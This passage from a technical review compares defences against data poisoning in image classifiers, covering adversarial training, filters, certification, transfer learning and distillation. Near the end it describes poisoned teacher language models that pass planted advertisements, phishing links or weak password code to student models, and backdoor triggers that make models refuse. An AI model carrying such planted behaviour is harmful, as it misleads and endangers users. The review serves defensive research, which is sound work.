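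Adversarial training also gives the network a harder task, because the network has to give the right answer throughout the ball around each training picture, not only at the picture itself. This requires a more complicated boundary between classes, and so a larger network and more examples. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 experiments in which robust accuracy rose with the size of the network and the amount of artificially generated training data. It puts the ceiling on robust accuracy near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. Higher-quality generated pictures make the training more efficient, but a larger network needs more computation for every pass that the search repeats.

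Loss of accuracy remains common in recent work. The method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy against a combination of attacks by about five points, but accuracy on clean data fell slightly, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

The size of the loss is also hard to compare across studies. RobustBench, a public record of test-time robustness, lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 and 30 for ImageNet at a budget of 4. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares such models with ordinary ones and warns that figures from general leaderboards mix different network designs. A fair comparison requires training the same design with and without the defence. RobustBench measures robustness to attacks on finished models, so a high ranking is not evidence of protection against poisoning.

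Poison immunity usually lowers accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does, but not always. Geiping and colleagues normally cropped and flipped the training pictures at random, but not in their MetaPoison tests. In those tests, simulating gradient matching lowered accuracy from 86.11% to 78.40%, about twice the loss in their other tests that trained a model from scratch.

### Choosing settings without knowing the attacker

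A developer has to choose a budget before knowing whether there is an attack or how strong it is. In the transfer tests, where the attacker's budget was 16, raising the defender's budget from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy by another 19 points with no measurable benefit, since one attack in 20 succeeded at either setting. Against stability attacks, however, only a budget twice the attacker's guarantees protection.

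Other defences have similar settings, such as the amount of noise added to the weight updates. Adding this noise hardly slows training, but in the transfer tests the two lower noise levels left the attack's success rate at 100%. The highest level lowered accuracy by 22 points and still let 85% of attacks succeed. A developer cannot tell which setting is right without a known attack to test against.

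Average accuracy can also hide uneven losses across classes. Adversarial training is likely to reduce accuracy more on cats than on ships, because cats and dogs differ partly in fine details that a small perturbation can reverse, while a ship has a distinctive outline that survives. A developer who cares about particular classes should check the accuracy of each one.

How often the developer must pay these costs depends on the kind of poisoning. Availability poisoning shows up as a drop in accuracy on clean test pictures, so a developer who has some can train normally first and use adversarial training only when needed. If a share $p$ of datasets turns out to be poisoned, the average cost is

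$$1+p\,(k+1)$$

times that of ordinary training. With seven steps and one poisoned dataset in 20, this is 1.4, compared with 8 for using adversarial training every time. The developer also keeps full accuracy on the other 19 datasets. Against targeted poisoning or a backdoor, which accuracy does not reveal, the same developer would have to use the defence on every run, including every later retraining on new data.

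### Cheaper defences against the same attacks

Against availability poisoning, JPEG compression often works about as well as adversarial training and takes almost no computing time. Filters are better suited to targeted poisoning, where most of the data is clean. Yang and colleagues found that only a few of the poisons may matter. When they trained networks from scratch, about 8% of the 500 gradient-matching poisons were enough for the attack to succeed. In transfer learning, however, about 90% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons were necessary, because it is easier to make a picture resemble the target in that setting.

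Their method, EPIC, looks for the poisons that matter. As training goes on, the gradients of these poisons move away from those of their own class, but also differ from one another. EPIC works as follows:

1. Train normally for a few epochs, so that the poisons begin to stand apart.
2. In each class, find a set of pictures whose gradients best represent the rest.
3. Assign every picture to the most similar of these representatives.
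4. Discard any representative to which no other picture belongs, and repeat from step 2 every few epochs.

Searching for isolated pictures takes time, but training on fewer pictures makes up for some of it. The table compares defences against gradient matching on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The attacker's budget was 8, and each model trained from scratch for 40 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Minutes |
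|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.48 | 15 |
| Poison immunity, $s=0.5$ | 1 | 90.67 | 122 |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7 | 90.92 | 22 |
| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.20 | 31 |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.13 | 40 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 | 91.86 | 145 |
| Noise added to the weight updates | 2 | 70.34 | 16 |

EPIC gave nearly the same protection and accuracy as poison immunity in less than a fifth of the time. It remained practical at 200 epochs, where it took 1 hour 50 minutes instead of 1 hour 18 minutes and cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 2.3%. It was less effective against a hidden-trigger backdoor, where it cut the success rate from 78.54% to 11.55% and accuracy fell by 6 points.

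Han and colleagues later tested EPIC and got less favourable results. It held gradient matching's success rate to between 5% and 10%, but discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, including only about 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing as many pictures at random would have caught about 200. The attack may have failed anyway because EPIC removed some of the few poisons that mattered. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of trials with or without EPIC, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported a drop from 40% to zero. Both results come from small samples, of 20 and ten poisoned datasets.

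Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, needs some verified examples to compare with the rest of the data. For CIFAR-10, they used 22 pictures, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones overall. Training the comparison network took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 pictures with it took four minutes. A developer can reuse the trained network.

Against Bullseye Polytope with a budget of 16, SAGE reduced the attack's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 94.58% to 93.75%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by 14 points in Geiping and colleagues' version of this test. When Han and colleagues trained from scratch, SAGE lowered accuracy by about five points. The pictures SAGE discarded are probably not the main reason, because Deep k-NN discarded only about 200 in the same test and accuracy fell by just as much.

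The running times for SAGE don't include the human work of verification. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered pictures but not labels. A developer may therefore need a forensic investigation to find even two poisoned examples. The clean examples must also cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, the filter discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, compared with about 200 when the classes were balanced.

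Backdoors are harder for SAGE to stop. Four backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled examples succeeded at least about 90% of the time without a defence, and between 13% and 46% of the time with SAGE. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rate of all four to about 10% or less, but also reduced accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

Filters can also lower accuracy without giving any protection. The spectral signatures filter did not help against Geiping and colleagues' checkerboard patch, and it reduced accuracy from 92% to 77%. Pasting in pieces of other training pictures worked better and took no longer than ordinary training.

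One advantage of poison immunity over these faster methods is that Geiping and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew about it. Yang and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade EPIC by making the important poisons resemble one another, but they do not test this. An attacker might evade SAGE by making the poisons so varied that a defender can learn little about the others from the verified ones. Han and colleagues leave that test to future work.

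### Defences with a guarantee

Certification methods prove that no attack within stated limits can change a model's answer. Such a proof is stronger evidence than an experiment, which covers only the attacks tried. But these methods have so far worked only for small models or restricted kinds of training.

One method divides the training data among many models and lets them vote. Each training example affects only one model, so an attacker who alters $m$ examples can change at most $m$ votes. Every vote that moves from the winning class to the runner-up shortens the lead by two, so the answer is safe if

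$$\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}>2m$$

A lead of 1,000 votes therefore protects against 499 altered examples, but the developer has to train and store all the models, and each learns from only a small part of the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble of 3,000 models for MNIST that takes about 20 hours to train.

Their own method needs only one model and typically less than doubles the training time. It keeps a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could have after an allowed attack:

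1. Start with the exact initial weights, which the attacker cannot change.
2. For each example in a batch, compute the lowest and highest gradient it could produce with any allowed change and any weights in the current ranges.
3. Assume that the attacker has altered whichever $n$ examples move each weight furthest, and widen the ranges accordingly.
4. After training, check whether a test input gets the same answer for all weights in the final ranges.

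The ranges are wider than necessary because they combine the worst case for each weight. No real attacker could achieve all these worst cases at once, since the examples that do the most harm to one weight may not do the most harm to another. The excess grows with every update, so useful guarantees often require large batches or few epochs. On MNIST, the method produced guarantees against false labels in seconds, but the 3,000-model ensemble gave stronger ones in every case tested.

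Sosnin and colleagues also applied the method to a small network that separates normal from abnormal eye scans. They retrained only its last layer, on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which came from a class that might be poisoned. An attacker would have had to mislabel at least 600 of those 3,000 scans to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to the network's accuracy before retraining. The guarantees against backdoors were much weaker, because they also have to cover changes to the input at test time. In a driving experiment, the method likewise covered only the final layers of a network that predicts steering angles.

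Exact guarantees avoid unnecessarily wide ranges but require far more computing. On a toy problem with 128 training points and at most one false label, an exact calculation produced ranges with a total width 22 times smaller, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attack, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most harmful attack allowed and proves that no other does more harm. They tested this method on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and a one-hour limit. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove its answer exact for at most five false labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. With more false labels, the calculation still gave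 a valid guarantee, but not necessarily the best one. Each guarantee applies to only one set of initial weights and one order of the training data, so a developer who changes either must repeat the calculation.

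## Robustness when one model is built from another's weights

A developer without the resources for adversarial training can download the weights of a base model that someone else has trained adversarially. The developer then continues training on their own data, updating either all the weights or only the last layer. If the base model's robustness carried over, this could provide a defence in as little time as ordinary training takes.

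Researchers use the word "transfer" for several outcomes of building one model from another's weights. The new model may classify ordinary pictures well, resist adversarial examples at test time, or resist poison in the data used to retrain it. It can have one of these properties without the others. The direct evidence on poisoning comes from two experiments, and the rest of the evidence concerns accuracy on ordinary pictures or test-time attacks.

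### Poison in the new model's data

Geiping and colleagues trained a base network on CIFAR-10 with poison immunity, which simulates a small poisoning attack in every batch. They then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained from random weights on CIFAR-10 without any defence. The Bullseye Polytope attack had poisoned 1% of the pictures, with a budget of 16. The table compares the result with two of their other tests.

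| Base network | Last layer | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No defence | 100 | 91.97 |
| Poison immunity | No defence | 20 | 88.66 |
| Poison immunity | Poison immunity | 10 | 88.64 |

Most of the protection therefore came from the base network's weights. With 20 trials per row, the attack succeeded 20, four and two times. The difference between four and two could easily be chance. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the 100% observed in the first row.

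The frozen layers help because they limit where the attacker can move a poisoned picture. Let $g(x)$ be the representation that these layers produce for a picture $x$. Suppose the attacker alters a cat picture $x$ by $\delta$ to bring its representation close to that of a target dog $t$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(t)\|\;\ge\;\|g(x)-g(t)\|-\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|$$

If the cat starts 5 units from the dog and allowed changes can move it at most 1 unit, the poisoned cat stays at least 4 units away. In an ordinary network, the same change to the pixels might move it all 5 units. Geiping and colleagues' plots fit this explanation, since the poisons did not gather around the target even though the last layer had no defence.

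The inequality does not rule out every attack. An attacker can choose cats that already lie close to the dog, and many poisons that each move a little in the same direction may still shift the class boundary. The argument also does not apply to false labels or large stickers.

The experiment used the same task before and after retraining. Geiping and colleagues consider this a hard case for a defence, because features that already suit the task make the attack easier. But developers usually retrain a model for a new task, where robust features may fit less well. In the paper's one test with features from another dataset, CIFAR-100, the Convex Polytope attack still succeeded 40% of the time. That test used a different attack and few trials, so the change of dataset may not explain this result.

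Geiping and colleagues also tested undefended retraining with only one attack and one kind of base network. They did not try it on a model made by ordinary adversarial training, although most robust models available for download are made that way. They also did not retrain all the layers of a robust base network on poisoned data without a defence.

### Poison in the base model's data

Tao and colleagues tested the reverse case in 2021, with poison in the base network's data and clean data for the new task. They trained the base network on CIFAR-10 without human labels, by having it predict how far each picture had been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). This task requires some knowledge of what objects look like upright.

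Although nobody can mislabel the pictures in such training, an attacker can still poison it by adding a faint pattern that indicates the angle, which serves as the label.

Tao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the network's representations, using clean pictures with their ordinary labels. The representations were poor when the base network had received standard training on poisoned pictures. Adversarial training improved the final clean accuracy under all five attacks. In some cases, the resulting representations were slightly better than those from standard training on clean pictures.

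This is evidence that adversarial training of a base model can protect a later model from availability poisoning. The experiment used single runs of one network design on small images, and the new task reused the images from the old one. Tao and colleagues measured clean accuracy, so the experiment does not show whether the new classifier would resist poison in its own data.

An adversarially trained base model from an untrusted source could pass on a stronger backdoor than an ordinary base model would. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor triggered by a sticker, and Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors that survive further training. Neither paper tests the two effects together.

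### Frozen and retrained layers under test-time attack

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019), Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues investigated which layers make a network robust. They divided adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks each, reset some of the last blocks, and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the final blocks, but fell suddenly as they included more. They concluded that robustness lies mainly in the feature extractor, the layers that produce the representation.

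Another experiment used a CIFAR-100 network as the base for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a normally trained base and a new last layer, clean accuracy was 83.05% and robust accuracy was zero. With an adversarially trained base, clean accuracy was 72.05% and robust accuracy was 17.70%. The new model gained some robustness from its base without adversarial training of its own, but its robust accuracy was much lower than the 45.84% of a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 directly.

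Robustness transferred better when the new task was similar to the original one. Shafahi and colleagues trained a base network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then gave it a new last layer. Robust accuracy was 25.16% when the new layer was for the same classes and 15.86% when it was for the other half.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) also transferred a model from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but used a smaller network. The table shows both studies' results, in percentages, when the base model was robust and the new training data was clean. Each attack had full access to the new model.

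| Study | Retrained layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Last layer | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | All, with a penalty | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| Davchev and colleagues | Last layer | 64.9 | 12.0 |
| Davchev and colleagues | Last block | 84.6 | 12.5 |
| Davchev and colleagues | All | 91.4 | 0.0 |

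Retraining every layer on clean pictures gave the best clean accuracy but removed almost all the robustness. Davchev and colleagues found a good compromise in retraining one block, which added about 20 points of clean accuracy over retraining the last layer alone and lost no robustness. That model also correctly classified 81.6% of adversarial examples made on a separate, ordinary network.

A robust last layer cannot make up for fragile features. When Davchev and colleagues froze an ordinary base network and trained only its last layer adversarially, clean accuracy was 52.2% and robust accuracy was zero.

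The penalty in the table is meant to stop the network from forgetting its robust features. Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers while keeping each picture's representation close to the one the base network gives it:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\;L(w,\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta^*}(x)\|_2$$

Here $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\theta$ is the other weights, $\theta^*$ is their values in the base network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second row shows the result with $\lambda$ at 0.0000001, where the penalty had almost no effect. With $\lambda$ at 0.005, the new model was as robust as one with frozen features and had about 7 points more clean accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy to 73.39%, close to the result for frozen features. The comparison with frozen features is not exact, because Shafahi and colleagues randomly cropped and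 flipped the pictures only when the features were frozen.

The same penalty might also help against feature collision, because it would keep a poisoned picture's representation near the one the robust base network gives it, and so away from the target's. Shafahi and colleagues used only clean training data, so this remains untested.

They also found that a weak test can make a model seem to have inherited robustness. When they added five layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet base, robust accuracy against a standard attack rose from zero to 6.61%. The new layers had fitted the training data so closely that the loss became nearly flat, leaving the attack little gradient to follow. An attack with a different loss brought robust accuracy back to zero.

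### How much robustness the features guarantee

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved limits on how much a test-time attack can harm a model with a linear last layer. Such a model gives class $j$ the score $f_j(x)=W_j\,g(x)$, where $W_j$ is the last layer's weights for that class. If the model assigns $x$ to class $y$, no attack within the budget can change the answer as long as

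$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The left side is the furthest an attack can move the representation. The right side is the distance from the representation to the nearest class boundary. For example, if "dog" leads "cat" by 2 points and the two classes' weights differ by 4, the boundary between them is 0.5 away. An attack can't turn the answer into "cat" if no allowed change moves the representation more than 0.5.

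The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because an attack may move the representation far without changing the prediction. Nern and colleagues retrained the last layer of a robust CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10. The condition held for 13.4% of the test images, and the attack failed on all of these, but it failed on 42.2% of the test images overall.

Another of their results concerns the average loss. Define the network's sensitivity $S$ as the average, over a set of pictures, of the furthest that an attack can move the representation. With the usual loss for classifiers,

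$$\text{average loss under attack}-\text{average clean loss}\;\le\;2\,S\,\max_i\|W_i\|_2$$

For the CIFAR-10 model, $S$ was 0.98 and the largest weight norm was 4.4, so the bound on the increase in loss was about 8.6. The actual increase was 0.74. The bound is too loose to predict the increase, but it gives a reason to keep the last layer's weights small. When Nern and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the increase fell to 0.46.

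Sensitivity is also useful because a developer can measure it on unlabelled images before retraining. The next table compares sensitivity with robust accuracy after retraining, in per cent. The base networks were adversarially trained, then retrained without a defence.

| Base dataset | New task | Sensitivity before retraining | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
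| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 2.11 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outdoor scenes | 1.05 | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 53.2 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Outdoor scenes | 2.75 | 85.3 | 85.8 |

Freezing the features was better in all three tests with the CIFAR-100 network but in none with the ImageNet network. On its own dataset, the ImageNet network had a sensitivity of only 1.27. Nern and colleagues suggest that its features became fragile on CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures because these tiny images, when enlarged to ImageNet size, look unlike anything in its training data. Retraining all the layers lets the network adapt to the enlarged images.

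This complicates the advice to freeze a robust base model. The argument about feature collision also depends on low sensitivity on the new pictures, since otherwise a small change to a picture can move its representation a long way. Developers who hope frozen features will block such poison should therefore first measure sensitivity on their own data, although low sensitivity doesn't guarantee protection.

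*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) explains more abstractly why adversarial training of the base model matters even when the new task uses ordinary training. It assumes that each input combines a few hidden features, drawn from the same set in both tasks. Training a base network on clean data can leave units that each respond to many features, so an attacker can make small changes to many features that add up inside one unit. If adversarial training leaves each unit responding to a single feature, a new last layer trained on clean data is also robust when those units are frozen. The result depends on the two tasks sharing their features, which may not hold when a developer moves, for example, from animal photographs to medical scans.

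### Better accuracy after transfer

A robust base model can also improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks. With frozen features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12, including CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29%). Retraining all the layers narrowed the difference on CIFAR-10 to 98.70% against 97.72%, and on some tasks there was no clear difference.

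These figures are all clean accuracies, since Salman and colleagues did not attack the new models. They distinguish their work from that of Shafahi and colleagues, who studied robustness on the new task. Clean accuracy and robustness can differ sharply. Davchev and colleagues' fully retrained network had 91.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

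Salman and colleagues also chose the base network's adversarial budget separately for each task to maximize accuracy. The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, measured over the whole image rather than per pixel. For most other tasks, the best budget was about a tenth as large. A base network chosen this way may therefore have had little robustness to pass on.

Different budgets probably also explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust ImageNet base lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.49% to 88.33%. They used one fixed per-pixel budget, whereas Salman and colleagues searched over budgets and network designs.

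### How retraining brings fragile features back

The earlier two-class example shows why robustness disappears when every layer can change. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features. If a developer then continues with ordinary training on clean data, these features regain their weights because they help prediction, and accuracy under a test-time attack falls from 83.6% to 15.6%.

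Suppose the new data contains poison that reverses the weak features. Ordinary training then gives these features negative weights. Clean accuracy falls from 84.1% to about 59% by the time the weights reach a quarter of their final size, and to 15.9% by the end. Starting from robust weights only delays the damage. If the developer instead freezes a feature extractor that passes on only the strong feature, accuracy stays at 84.1% no matter how the attacker changes the weak ones.

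Real networks are more complicated, and a low learning rate or a short training run might preserve some protection. But in the test-time results, retraining removed nearly all the robustness even when the new data was clean, so it is unsafe to assume that a fully retrained network still resists poison.

Fine-tuning can change robustness within a few hundred updates. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models as they were fine-tuned with seven methods, which updated different parts of the network. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10%.

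The base network in that study was trained in the ordinary way, and the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1. The initial rise therefore came from learning the new task, and the later decline does not measure how fast a model loses robustness gained from adversarial training. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models to future work. Their explanation still fits the two-class example, because they attribute the decline to fragile features that the network learns from the new data.

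Robustness declined more steeply on harder tasks. CIFAR-10 classes resemble classes the base network had already been trained on, and robustness changed little as accuracy improved. Distinguishing 200 bird species requires finer details, and robustness fell sharply as accuracy rose by the last ten points. Methods that adjusted a small number of weights inside the network usually balanced accuracy and robustness better than retraining all the layers or only the last one. Retraining only the last layer did poorly here partly because the frozen features were not robust to begin with.

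Developers can avoid much of the loss through robust fine-tuning, which continues adversarial training while retraining all the layers. Davchev and colleagues reached 41.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way from a robust CIFAR-100 base, compared with 36.1% when they trained adversarially from random weights. Starting from an ordinary base gave 39.2%, so the base's robustness accounted for only about two of the five points gained. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) notes that developers usually keep the budget fixed, and proposes changing it during training when the base is not robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still calls robustness during fine-tuning an open challenge.

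Adversarial fine-tuning removes the saving in computing time that made a robust base model attractive. Shafahi and colleagues found that the better method depends on how much data the developer has. With few CIFAR-100 images per class, training a new last layer on frozen, robust ImageNet features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning and was three times faster. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust model, but its clean accuracy was still lower.

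## Robustness when one model produces another's training data

Developers often train a small model (the student) to copy the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), a method known as distillation. The two need not share any weights, so any robustness or poisoning the student picks up from the teacher comes through those outputs. Developers who have adversarially trained a teacher want its students to be robust too, and experiments with test-time attacks show that they sometimes are. Robustness to these attacks does not guarantee protection against poisoning, because a teacher can resist altered inputs and still give the attacker's answer to ordinary ones.

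### Copying a robust image classifier

An image classifier gives each class a probability, such as 70% dog, 25% cat and 5% horse. Distillation trains the student to reproduce these probabilities:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x),\,T(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T(x)$ and $S_\theta(x)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a picture $x$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ. Training uses unaltered pictures, so it skips the slow search for perturbations.

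Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used this method to copy adversarially trained networks into MobileNetV2, which has about a fifth as many weights as a ResNet-18. They also developed a version called ARD, which trains the student on adversarial examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

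The search for $\delta$ is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, but the student is trained to give the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, against a twenty-step attack with a budget of 8. All the training data was clean. WideResNet is a much larger network than ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student, clean pictures only | Student, ARD |
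|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46 | 38.21 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75 | 5.46 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61 | 21.69 | 50.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 28.36 | 1.30 | 27.64 |

Distillation from the robust ResNet-18 using only clean images gave the student most of the teacher's robustness. It took about 5 hours, compared with 41 for adversarial training of the same student. But when the adversarially trained WideResNet was the teacher, almost no robustness transferred on either dataset.

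ARD was far more reliable, but it took as long as adversarial training. Much of the student's robustness came from its own adversarial examples, since a teacher with no robustness still produced a student with 44.61% robust accuracy. When Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 adversarially without a teacher, it reached 46.90% on CIFAR-10 and 22.80% on CIFAR-100, so a robust teacher added three to five points. A faster version of ARD, which reuses gradients, took about 5 hours and reached 37.07% with the TRADES teacher.

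### When a stronger teacher produces a weaker student

The student trained from the WideResNet had a robust accuracy of only 5.46%, but its clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's. This resembles the result of ordinary training, possibly because of the teacher's confidence. If a teacher is almost certain about every training picture, its probabilities give the student little information beyond the label. Another test by Goldblum and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Giving the true labels a weight of just 0.05 in the loss cut the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18's student from 38.21% to 9.65%, while its clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%.

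A student's robustness also depends on how long its teacher was trained. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), students trained on clean images reached nearly 40% robust accuracy when they copied a teacher that had trained for 20 epochs, but 0% when they copied the same teacher after 200 epochs. The paper connects this with the overfitting that sets in late in adversarial training.

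Copying answers on clean pictures has another weakness. Two networks can agree about a picture while one of them changes its answer much faster as the pixels change. For a small budget, the most that a per-pixel attack can add to the loss is roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

which depends on the gradient at the picture as well as the answer. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) therefore trains the student to match the teacher's gradients too, and proves that under certain assumptions the student is then at least as robust as the teacher.

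Adding adversarial examples to the student's training does not remove the problem of overconfident teachers. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used a successor to ARD to distill publicly available robust networks into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The last column gives the share of training images for which an adversarial example made against the student also fooled the teacher.

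| Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Student's robust accuracy (%) | Attacks that carry over to the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 56.94 | 52.21 | 98.1 |
| 64.20 | 50.94 | 67.7 |
| 63.38 | 41.08 | 14.9 |
| 73.71 | 44.07 | 19.9 |

The most robust teacher's student was eight points worse than the least robust teacher's student. Earlier researchers attributed such results to the difference in size between teacher and student, but Lee and Chung found no consistent relation with the teacher's size. The two teachers in the bottom rows stayed highly confident on pictures that fooled the student, and their students overfitted, losing five to seven points of robust accuracy between their best epoch and their last. Lee and Chung's method gives such pictures less weight, which improved robustness on three datasets. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore test a student trained from it rather than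 rely on the teacher's rank among robust models.

### Faults that appear on ordinary inputs

These results all concern test-time attacks on models trained with clean data. If an attacker has poisoned the teacher, the student's training data may visibly contain the answers the attacker wanted.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker, such as a contractor, who can only add examples to the teacher's instruction data. The main attack needed no trigger and made the model insert an advertisement for "Gibble", an invented company, into otherwise useful answers. For example, a summary of a complaint about broken glass ended by suggesting a Gibble product.

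In one version, the attacker poisoned 25 of the teacher's 10,000 examples to affect a single task, summarising product reviews. In the other, the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples across many tasks, and Chaudhari and colleagues also measured the effect on tasks that neither model had trained on. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were the kind the attacker wanted.

| Planted behaviour | Teacher and student | Teacher | Student |
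|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, one task | Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Advertisement, one task | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6 | 74.6 |
| Advertisement, unseen tasks | Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 5.6 | 33.4 |
| Advertisement, unseen tasks | Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B | 1.6 | 46.8 |
| Phishing link, one task | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| Code that creates guessable passwords | Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 75.8 | 88.5 |

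The student's rate was higher in every row, and much higher on unseen tasks, though the difference in the first row is within the variation between runs. The poison rates help explain the increase. In the attack on many tasks, 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained the advertisement. The trained teacher put it into about 69% of its answers on the student's tasks, so it would have appeared in roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training examples.

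Standard knowledge tests did not reveal the attack, since poisoned and clean models scored about the same. Automatic filters also missed it. A perplexity-based filter scored the poisoned answers as more fluent than the clean ones, and a language model used to rate bias scored both equally low. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as forbidding a review summary to recommend other products. That rule would catch this attack, but only if the developer thought to write it beforehand.

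Training the teacher on perturbed inputs doesn't stop it from passing faulty answers to the student. Even if the training succeeds perfectly, so that $T(x+\delta)=T(x)$ for every allowed change, the student still copies $T(x)$, and robustness doesn't ensure that $T(x)$ is a good answer. If a robust teacher recommends Gibble for an ordinary review, it will also recommend Gibble when the review contains a misspelled word. ARD could make matters worse, because it would train the student to give the teacher's faulty answer throughout the ball around each input.

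Adversarial training of the teacher can help the student only if it removes the fault from the teacher's own answers. It does this for faint patterns in correctly labelled pictures, but not for poisoned answers.

### Backdoors and the form of the teacher's output

A backdoor passes less easily from teacher to student, because the student's training prompts rarely contain the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models did not reliably survive distillation. The paper then introduced triggers made of several common words. The full combination is rare, but the separate words appear often in the student's training data and slightly shift the teacher's probabilities towards the attacker's answer.

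Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used the words "name", "difference" and "many" as triggers of this type. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests containing the trigger. They trained some students on the teacher's text and others on its probabilities for each next token, using either lists of numbers or answers to everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that the students refused.

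| Teacher and student | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, instructions |
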